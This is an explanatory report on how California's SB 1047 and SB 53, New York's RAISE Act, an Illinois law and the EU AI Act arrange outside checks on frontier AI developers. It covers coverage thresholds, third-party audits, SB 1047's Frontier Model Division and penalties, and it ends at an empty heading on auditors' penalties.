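# Oversight designs in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

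## Who can check a frontier AI developer, and how

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have drafted laws that require these companies to manage the severe risks that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a large cyberattack, or escapes its developer's control. Most of the information an outsider would need to judge how a company handles these risks is inside the company, in test logs, internal emails and what its staff know. Legislators therefore also had to decide who could examine that information.

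### Which companies the laws cover

In the opening findings of SB 53, the state's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators explained why they singled out these companies. They wrote that advanced systems could assist hacking and biological attacks or get out of control. They found that the leading developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The legislators also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that those companies might pose catastrophic risks later and that the state might then need another law.

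The four measures use thresholds to separate one group of developers from another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which developers get more scrutiny if some quantity exceeds a fixed value.

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (each roughly one addition or multiplication), counting both the original training run and any later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer counts as large, and has the heaviest duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Compute is a proxy for how capable the model may be, and revenue for how much compliance work the company can afford. So a start-up with $80 million in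 revenue and a model above the compute threshold has light duties, a bank with billions in revenue and no such model has none, and a small frontier developer owned by a technology giant counts as large.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and no revenue test. The law presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold carry "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for their providers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the two thresholds amounts to only about twenty months of growth.

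Earlier proposals based coverage on spending rather than revenue. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. A draft of New York's RAISE Act covered companies that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A well-funded start-up with few customers could easily meet a spending threshold but fall short of $500 million in revenue.

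None of these compute thresholds measures danger. Better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms can all make a model more capable without more compute, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute as an initial filter for deciding which models need a closer look. Fixed thresholds also cover more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, though one developer may own many of them. A more awkward problem is that outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for how much compute it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm the training compute a company reports. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem, since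 they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

### Three ways of checking

Suppose a developer has announced that it tests every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons and finishes the tests before release.

Mandatory disclosure laws require the developer to publish documents or file them with an agency, and leave readers to judge them. For example, a developer might post its testing policy and, with each release, a summary of results. A university biologist might notice that the newest summary omits a test included in the previous three and ask about it publicly. If the company ignores her, she has no way to find out more.

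In a third-party audit, an outside body, which the developer usually hires and pays, checks whether the developer meets a stated set of requirements. If the auditor learns from test logs and staff interviews that a model went on sale four days before the tests ended, it puts this in the audit report but has no power to stop the sale.

Under direct supervision, a government body obtains information from the developer, examines its models or processes, and orders changes. For example, an official could demand the developer's logs, have experts rerun its biological tests, and order it to withdraw a model until the safeguards work. The European Commission's AI Office has held such powers since 2 August 2026 (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

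Under SB 53, developers send incident reports and confidential risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law requires the office to receive, review, pass on and summarize these documents, which makes this a form of disclosure rather than supervision.

Disclosure is the cheapest of the three and the easiest to pass into law. Its weakness is that the developer writes the documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and that a reader of public documents can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They favor private auditors partly because governments may lack the technical staff and speed to do all the checking themselves.

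An auditor that depends on its client for fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Giving auditors access also creates a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers third parties in general, so it gives little idea of how often auditors are responsible, but even one leak of a frontier model would be serious.

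Legislators can combine private audits, public disclosure and government review, and mostly they have. SB 1047 required private audits, made developers publish a redacted copy of each audit report, and let the state attorney general ask for the full one. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, goes further. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a federal official would license and oversee private verification organizations, much as the United States already supervises the accounting firms that audit public companies. The largest developers would each have to retain one of these organizations.

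### Auditing a company and testing a model

A model evaluation tests the model, for example whether it can walk a novice through growing a dangerous virus and whether its refusals hold up against someone determined to get around them. An audit examines the developer. It checks whether the developer ran the tests it was obliged to run, whether the results reached the person who approved the release, and whether the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) were secured as the security policy requires.

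Tests of a model and checks on whether its developer follows its own procedures can give different results. A model may pass every test even though the company's staff routinely skip a required sign-off, and the next model may be the one that needed it. A company may also follow its procedures perfectly and still release a model that a competent tester could break in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues add that testing released models cannot be enough, because a model that the developer uses only internally can also cause harm.

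The word "audit" has several meanings in this field, which causes some confusion. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for a broad inspection that includes evaluating systems and checking the company's claims. Homewood and colleagues discuss a much narrower check of whether a company follows its own safety framework, and call it a "review" because an audit usually implies a more formal process. In the state laws, "audit" means a check on compliance with the law's requirements.

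### Five questions to ask of each law

Homewood and colleagues break a compliance review into six practical questions, such as who conducts it and what information the reviewer may use. Five similar questions are enough to compare laws that rely on different kinds of checking.

1. Who looks? It may be a public official, a private auditor or anyone with an internet connection. For an auditor it also matters who chooses and pays, and whether anybody checks the auditor's competence.

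2. What may they see? Published documents show how a company means to govern itself. Internal reports, staff interviews and direct access to models show progressively more of what it does. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-step scale of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest step. On the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two steps not yet feasible.

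3. Against what standard do they judge? This could be a duty in the statute, a technical standard or the developer's own promises.

4. Who receives the result? SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read an unredacted audit report on request, whereas the Illinois law promises officials a redacted copy.

5. What follows a failure? The answer ranges from an embarrassing paragraph on a website to a fine or an order to take a model off the market.

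Strength in one part of an oversight design can hide weakness in another. If an auditor has complete access to a company but only a weak standard to apply, even a thorough report will establish very little.

### Whose standard the auditor applies

The third question deserves the most care, because two laws can both require "an annual independent audit" and mean quite different things by it.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have had an auditor check whether a developer met the duties in the statute itself. These included taking reasonable care to prevent a model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and damage on a similar scale. The developer would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, but a court hearing a lawsuit would also have considered the protocol's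 quality, including whether it was inferior to those of developers with comparably powerful models.

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of 2026 covers different things. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics the framework must address. It sets no limit on acceptable risk and no standard for how good the safeguards must be, so a developer can comply with weak commitments. The auditor can report a missing topic, a broken commitment or a misleading public statement.

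A developer might release a new model every month and commit, in its framework, to testing for biological risk once a year. If it runs the yearly test on schedule, an auditor who applies the framework would find that it complied on that point. An auditor who applies a duty of reasonable care could find that it carelessly left eleven models a year untested. Homewood and colleagues call the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. Anthropic limits its own voluntary reviews to the first kind, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's description of their scope as "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

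The argument for the narrower standard is that an auditor can apply it. There is no settled measure of whether a frontier model is safe enough, so a private firm auditing for reasonable care would have to devise its own. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the industry group TechNet objected even to the Illinois audit on these grounds, complaining of "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection would have been stronger against SB 1047. Publication also makes up for some of what the auditor cannot do, since anyone can read a framework and call it weak. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

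The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* punishes companies for breaking their own commitments, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Such penalties give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because ambitious ones add legal exposure. Competition for reputation may push the other way, but it is hard to know how strongly until the laws have been in force for some years.

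### Timeline, February 2024 to August 2026

- 7 February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow in stages.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: The California Assembly and then the Senate pass the final SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53, a date on record in Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).
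- June 2025: The working group that Newsom set up after the veto publishes its report on frontier AI policy.
- 2 August 2025: EU duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act on condition of later amendments, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains.
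- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the chapter amendment, the later bill that rewrites the RAISE Act as agreed, with effect from 1 January 2027.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315, which the National Law Review identifies as the first state law to require annual independent audits; they start in 2028.
- 23 July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the federal FRONTIER Act.
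- 2 August 2026: The EU AI Office gains its powers to demand documents, evaluate models and require changes, and the Commission its power to fine providers.

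## SB 1047's Frontier Model Division and why it was dropped

Senator Scott Wiener's first draft of SB 1047, introduced on 7 February 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee frontier AI developers. The division would have been part of California's Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state government's own computer projects. Developers would have had to make safety determinations before training a model and report safety incidents, according to DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's summary from that month. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certification reports and published a summary of its findings.

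BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between that date and 3 September. Legislators moved the division and changed its powers in June, and Wiener removed it in August.

| Version | State overseer | What developers filed | Force of the state's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March and 5 June | Division in the Department of Technology | Safety determinations, protocols, test results, yearly certifications and incident reports, all to the division | Developers must implement it |
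| 20 June and 3 July | Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a board of five | Protocols, certifications and incident reports, to the division | Developers must consider it |
| 19 August onward | Government Operations Agency and a board of nine | Compliance statements and incident reports, to the attorney general; protocols published with redactions | Advisory |

### What developers would have sworn to

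The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the filings in the March version of the bill. That version applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others expected to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was one that made it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or to cause comparable harm.

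A developer that could rule this out filed a "positive safety determination" with the division, gave its reasons, and certified it under penalty of perjury. It was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not rule it out had to write a safety and security protocol, send the division a copy, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. After training, it had to test the model. If the tests were reassuring, the developer could make the determination then and file its methods and results. If they were not, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards, and it had to send the division an annual certification of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

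Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an officer could have been personally prosecuted for certifying that a model had no hazardous capability after seeing tests that showed one, but not for an honest mistake. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would have stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the remaining duties.

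By 5 June, Wiener had softened the test but extended the penalty of perjury to the yearly certification. The text of that date, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". A developer now needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, and the text specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

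### What the division could do with the filings

Much of the division's work would have been clerical or advisory. It would have had to review the certifications once a year and publish a summary, publish anonymized incident reports, and tell the attorney general about possible violations. It would also have had to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits under the act and appoint a committee to advise the governor on when an AI emergency might justify declaring a state of emergency. An earlier version, from March, also required it to run confidential forums where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law.

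Developers would, however, have been legally required to follow the division's guidance. Before training a covered model without an exemption, a developer had to "implement all covered guidance", which included anything the division published on managing the risks of such models. The protocol also had to meet any further criteria that the division set. The March definition of covered guidance was broader and included standards that experts in universities or nonprofits commonly recognized. At a hearing on 23 April, which CalMatters (2024) transcribed, Wiener told senators that he had agreed to amendments clarifying the definition. The June text limited it to guidance from the division, guidance from the federal standards institute NIST, and industry best practice.

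The division could also require developers to include other useful information in their yearly certifications, which was its only way to get more from a developer than the statute already listed. It could not demand test logs, interview staff or run its own tests on a model, nor could it fine a company, order a change or block a release. The only records it could request were those of companies operating large computing clusters. These companies had to record the identity and business purpose of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and keep those records for seven years.

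The attorney general would have had to sue to enforce the bill. The June text capped penalties at 10 percent of the market price of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, so a company that had spent $100 million on compute would have faced up to $10 million for the first and up to $30 million for later ones. A court could have ordered a developer to delete a model, but only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

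The timing of the filings limited the division further. It would have received the protocol before training began, but the certification with the test methods and results could arrive up to 30 days after the developer put the model on sale. If the results showed that the developer had skipped a promised test for biological risk, the division's staff might not have found out until the public already had access to the model. They could then have written to the attorney general.

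### Who would have paid

Developers would have funded the division through fees, including one for each certification. The division could have charged only enough to cover its reasonable costs. The fees would have gone into a special fund that the division could spend only when the legislature appropriated the money, so its budget would still have depended on legislators every year.

The division might also have had only a handful of companies to charge fees in its first year or two, or none. An Assembly committee noted in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the compute that the bill required for coverage. The state would probably have had to advance the division's funding.

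According to Plural Policy, the Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, the holding list for bills with significant costs to the state, on 6 May and passed it by five votes to none ten days later. The Assembly committee's analysis a month later recorded that the bill had a fiscal effect but gave no estimate of the division's cost.

### The Assembly committee's changes in June

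The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June and passed it, with amendments, by eight votes to none. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), explains the amendments.

One amendment abolished the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the exemption was impossible to use because developers had to show that a model was safe before training it, but could not test it until it was trained. The committee agreed that this was confusing but did not make the exemption easier to get. It reasoned that exempting some models entirely made little sense if models above the threshold were risky enough to regulate. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol, assess the risks and certify its compliance every year.

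Another change let the division redefine a covered model from 1 January 2027. The committee thought a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that became dangerous or flood the division with paperwork about harmless ones. It was more worried about the rule for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Under the June text, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the compute needed for a new covered model. The committee compared this threshold with leaked figures for OpenAI's GPT-4, which it warned might be unreliable. Those figures put the initial training at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI reported that a model's behavior began to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as many. A safe model could plausibly become unsafe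 long before the company fine-tuning it became responsible for it.

The division would have had limited power to change the thresholds. It would have had to act through regulations that reflected the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to take advice from industry, academics and open-source developers. Only the legislature could have changed the requirement that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train, so if computing had become cheaper, dangerous models could have fallen outside the law without the division being able to respond.

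Together with a new job of accrediting auditors, this gave the division a say in which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them. The committee therefore wanted the division itself to be supervised. It moved the division from the Department of Technology to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency, under a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three of the board's five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. The committee hoped this mix would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias", but two of the five seats went to groups with a direct interest in where the thresholds were set.

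The June amendments that gave the division more control over who fell under the law also reduced its control over what the law required. The amendments replaced the duty to implement covered guidance, and the rule that protocols must meet the division's further criteria, with a duty to "consider" applicable guidance from the division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting bodies. The committee's commentary does not discuss this change. The division also lost its power to add items to the yearly certification. Instead, the signing officer had to describe how he or she had verified compliance, including the materials and tests used.

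### The objections

Business groups had opposed the bill from the start, mostly because of the duties it placed on developers. The Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the requirements vague and sometimes technically infeasible and pointed to the "potential criminal liability" they carried. OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against the bill. Crouse (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that the three companies' letters expressed worry that the bill would hold back the growth of AI.

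Anthropic, which said it supported SB 1047's aims, made the detailed case against the division itself. In a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a list of changes, including eliminating the division.

Anthropic argued in its letter that a state body could set the wrong standards for AI safety, because it is a field "where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". It said its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. A division whose staff had never built a frontier model would presumably do worse. Anthropic also called the division's mandate "broad yet vague" and said that, depending on its opinions or political agenda, the division might harm start-ups and independent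 developers as well as large companies.

Anthropic proposed that the state require developers to publish a protocol but let them decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol or that misrepresented it. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster. The division would have no standards to set and therefore nothing to do. The Government Operations Agency's only task would be to raise the coverage threshold over time so that fewer models fell under the law.

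Anthropic was one of the few companies that would have had to answer to the division. Its objection applies better to the 5 June text than to the version Wicks was considering, because by July developers only had to consider the guidance, as the letter acknowledged. That duty still mattered, since the state could seek large penalties before anything went wrong, and a company that had read the guidance and done something else would have had to explain why in court.

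The point about inexperience is harder to dismiss, since in 2024 almost everyone who had built a frontier model worked for a developer. But the same letter says that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and if so, leaving the standards to companies has an obvious drawback too. Liability after the fact is also a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. The bill partly addressed the worry about outdated standards by requiring the division to review its guidance at least every 24 months, but that is slow in a field where the leading models change several times a year.

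Most replies to the critics had come from the privacy committee, which insisted in its June analysis that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the bill created no state licensing regime. The licensing claim was accurate, since a developer never needed the division's permission to train or release a model. The committee did not address whether the division would have the expertise to write good guidance.

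### What replaced the division in August

On 15 August Wiener announced that the division had been dropped. Nathan Calvin gave the sponsors' explanation in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three groups that sponsored the bill, and he wrote that the change responded to stakeholders who "worried about excessive institutional overhead". He did not argue that the division would have worked well or badly.

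Three of the Frontier Model Division's tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the compute threshold, issue safety guidance and write regulations for auditors. The bill kept the Board of Frontier Models, gave it the job of overseeing the agency's work under the bill, and expanded it from five members to nine. The new seats were for experts in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety. Under the final text, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) summarizes, the board had to approve the agency's regulations before they could take effect.

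The amended bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, along with the yearly certifications, which were renamed "statements of compliance" and no longer made under penalty of perjury. Calvin noted that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still have applied to the statements. Developers would have had to publish redacted copies of the protocols and audit reports that the division would have received, and show the attorney general the unredacted versions on request.

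Wiener made other concessions at the same time, changing the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. He said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not all that it had asked for. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported his view that the changes took the company's concerns into account.

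Anthropic (2024) was only partly satisfied. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the company's proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He also pointed out that the bill kept some of the division's powers. The agency could now issue binding requirements for auditors, whereas the division's guidance for them had been optional. Because auditors would have to judge compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, the agency's rules for them might indirectly shape developers' safety standards. Amodei did not expect this to cause much trouble in practice, but the ambiguous wording worried him. The attorney general could also still ask a court for an order before any harm had occurred.

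Some of the overhead also remained. In *SB 53* (2025), staff of the same committee, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, still described SB 1047's board as "a new state agency".

### Whether the division would have supervised anyone

In every version of the bill, the division would mainly have received documents rather than supervised developers directly. It would have had plenty of information, but developers would have written nearly all of it about themselves. It could not have checked filings against anything inside the company, and only a court could have ordered a change.

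The division would also have set standards, and until June 2024 the bill gave it strong power to do so, even without inspectors. Under the 5 June text, a capable division could have told developers which tests to run and what their protocols must contain, and each developer would have had to comply or risk a lawsuit. The privacy committee removed most of that power two months before Wiener removed the division, so the August amendment, which got the attention, took away less than the division's name suggests.

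The three tasks that moved to the agency in August did not include the yearly review of developers' filings or the published summary of it, so California lost routine scrutiny of those filings. The attorney general's lawyers would have received statements and incident reports and could have asked for the protocols behind them, but their job is to bring cases, and they would most likely have asked after something had gone wrong. The division's staff would have routinely read every filing and could have noticed that one company's tests were less thorough than another's. It is less certain that they would have understood the filings, since the bill set no minimum for technical staff and the division's budget was at the legislature's discretion.

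In exchange, the public would have seen the protocols, which earlier versions of the bill would have sent only to the state. Sensitive parts would have been redacted, but outside researchers might still have read the protocols more expertly than a small new office could. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so Californians got neither the published protocols nor the agency and its board.

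## SB 1047's auditor requirement and the veto

After Senator Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, a private auditor was the only outsider who would have inspected a developer every year, even if nothing had gone wrong. Section 22603(e) of the enrolled bill, the final text that the California Legislature sent to Governor Newsom on 9 September 2024, would have required developers to hire one.

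### What section 22603(e) required

SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model, from 1 January 2026, to retain a third-party auditor each year to perform an independent audit "consistent with best practices for auditors". The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid it. The bill did not define an auditor or require a license, and it did not bar developers from hiring a firm that also sold them other services. Legislators left such matters to regulations that the Government Operations Agency would write.

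The auditor had a right to see unredacted materials as far as its work required. This plainly covered documents, but it is less clear whether it covered staff interviews or hands-on use of the model, and a reluctant developer could have disputed that. Two other duties would have made the auditor's job easier. The developer had to write its safety protocol objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. Before release, it also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. An auditor who doubted a biological test could therefore have worked out how to repeat it, but the bill did not expressly require the developer to provide the model for this.

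The auditor then had to write a report with four parts:

1. A detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply.
2. Any instances of noncompliance, with recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes.
3. A detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them real authority.
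4. The signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The third part could have been the most useful to an outsider. A developer might go a year without breaking a rule because its staff were careful or lucky, even though the executive responsible for compliance had no power to delay a launch. An auditor who only listed violations would have missed that weakness.

The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report conspicuously and send the same copy to the attorney general, who could have asked for the full one. It could have redacted only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. So it could not lawfully have redacted a finding just for being embarrassing, but it would have made the first judgment about what counted as a trade secret. The bill exempted the full report from California's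 public records law, so journalists could not have obtained it from the state.

In his overview of the August amendments, Calvin argued that auditing would help ensure that companies redacted appropriately. The limits on redaction were part of section 22603, so the next year's auditor could have checked whether the developer had followed them. This would have been a slow way to correct improper redactions, and the bill also set no deadline for publishing the report.

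The bill required the developer to keep the full report for as long as the model was available, plus five years. After an accident, the attorney general could have read what auditors had warned about in earlier years. Auditors had no duty to report alarming findings directly to the state, but the bill protected people who took such information to the attorney general. Its definition of a protected employee included contractors involved in assessing the risk of critical harm, so an auditor's staff may well have qualified.

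### Auditing for reasonable care

The audit would have covered compliance with "the requirements of this section", meaning all of section 22603. An auditor would have checked the developer's cybersecurity, its ability to shut a model down, its testing before release, its yearly statements of compliance and its incident reports. The duties of companies operating computing clusters and the protections for whistleblowers were in other sections, so the auditor would not have had to examine them.

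Some of these checks were simple. A developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an auditor could have checked the timing from the relevant emails. But section 22603 also required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. To report on those duties, the auditor would have had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough and whether the developer should have released the model.

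If a developer's protocol had given chemists one week to try to get nerve agent recipes out of a new model, the auditor would have had to ask whether one week was enough, perhaps knowing that a rival with a similar model had given them two months.

The bill listed four factors for judging reasonable care in a lawsuit, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Auditors would probably have used the same factors, and they could have compared protocols because the bill required every developer to publish a redacted version.

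Judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would still have been hard, and two competent auditors could have disagreed about the week of testing. Calvin defended reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. That fairly answers the charge that legislators had invented something unworkable. But courts usually apply the standard after someone has been hurt, and they hear evidence from both sides, whereas an auditor would have applied it in advance, using evidence mostly from the developer.

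### How the requirement changed between June and August

The 5 June version of the bill required the division to set up an "optional" accreditation process for third-party auditors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee's June amendments made auditing mandatory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

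This would have been a much stronger check than the one in the final bill, because an auditor could have kept a model off the market by refusing the certificate. From 2028, state-accredited private firms would have been doing something close to licensing, although the state itself would not have issued licenses.

The provisions for a certificate and accredited auditors lasted two weeks. The California Legislature's text of 3 July, which followed a hearing in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, replaced them with the annual audit and the four-part report. Developers would have sent the latest report to the division with their yearly certification. The division could have published nonbinding guidance on best practices for audits. An audit that found violations would no longer have stopped a release by itself, and this remained true in the enrolled bill.

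| Version | What the developer needed | Start | State control over auditors | Who received the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | No mandatory outside audit | None | Optional accreditation | Not applicable |
| 20 June | Certificate of compliance before use or release | 2028 | Accreditation by the division for three years, renewable | The division |
| 3 July | Annual audit and report | 2028 | Nonbinding guidance from the division | The division |
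| Enrolled bill | Annual audit and report | 2026 | Binding regulations from the Government Operations Agency | The public and the attorney general, both with redactions; the attorney general in full on request |

The August amendments removed the division and brought the first audits forward by two years. Calvin's overview describes the new rules and penalties for auditors but does not mention the earlier start, and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still gave the 2028 date on 19 August. A likely reason for the earlier start is that, without the division, no state office would have reviewed developers' filings every year, so waiting until 2028 would have left two years without a regular outside check.

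Binding rules for auditors replaced the division's guidance. The Government Operations Agency was to issue them every year, in consultation with academics, companies, government bodies and the open-source community. The rules had to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits and be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and its parent, NIST.

The first audit rules were due by 1 January 2027, a year after the audit duty would have begun. Throughout 2026, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to guide them, at a time when hardly anyone had audited a frontier developer. One auditor might have spent months on test logs while another read the protocol and interviewed two managers, and both could have claimed to meet the standard. These differences could have continued if the agency had missed its deadline, because the bill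 had no fallback rules for audits. One advantage of the early start was that the agency could have read some of the first published reports before finishing its regulations.

The bill also contained a cross-reference error. Section 22603(e)(2) required auditors to follow the regulations issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code, but subdivision (d) dealt with compute thresholds, and the audit rules were in subdivision (e). Subdivision (e) stated that its rules were binding, so a court would probably have disregarded the error.

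### What a developer could have lost

The enrolled bill kept the earlier caps on a developer's civil penalties, 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model whose training compute cost $150 million, the caps were:

- First violation: 10% × $150 million = $15 million.
- Later violation: 30% × $150 million = $45 million.

The bill based the calculation on average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company that trained on its own chips could not have lowered the cap by showing it had paid less. Salaries and research costs did not count.

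These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be catastrophic. A single injury could have been enough, and the theft of a model's weights after the developer had neglected its security probably could have been too.

A developer that simply skipped its audit would usually have been in that position, because failing to hire an auditor does not directly injure anyone. If the model later caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for the poor safeguards behind it, but winning a penalty for the missing audit would have required showing that an audit would have prevented the harm. The attorney general might also have argued that releasing an unaudited model was itself an imminent threat, but that would have been difficult if the developer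 could produce reassuring tests of its own.

The July text, by contrast, let the attorney general seek the same percentages for any failure to comply with section 22603, without showing harm. A developer with a $150 million model that skipped its audit in 2028 and again in 2029 would have risked penalties of up to $15 million for the first year and up to $45 million for the second. Calvin said the August change was a response to stakeholders' concerns about "premature enforcement".

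Some remedies against the developer remained:

- **A court order.** The attorney general could have asked a court to make the developer hire an auditor. The July text had allowed such orders only for models that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk, and the final text dropped that condition. But Calvin noted that under existing California law a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A judge might not have thought that a missing report met that test.
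- **A declaration.** A court could have declared that the developer had broken the law. This would have hurt the company's reputation and cost it nothing directly.
- **Legal fees and other relief.** The bill let the attorney general recover fees and costs, as well as damages and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". With no injury there would have been little to compensate, and a judge would probably have hesitated to use the last phrase to impose a fine that the bill withheld elsewhere.
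- **The statement of compliance.** After a skipped audit, the officer who signed the yearly statement would have had to admit the failure or give the attorney general a false document.

Skipping an audit would have been easy to notice, since the company would have had no report to post on its website or send to the attorney general. Most large companies would probably have complied to protect their reputations. A developer with something to hide would have had more reason to skip the audit, because a missing report could have damaged it less than a bad one.

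### The auditors' own penalties

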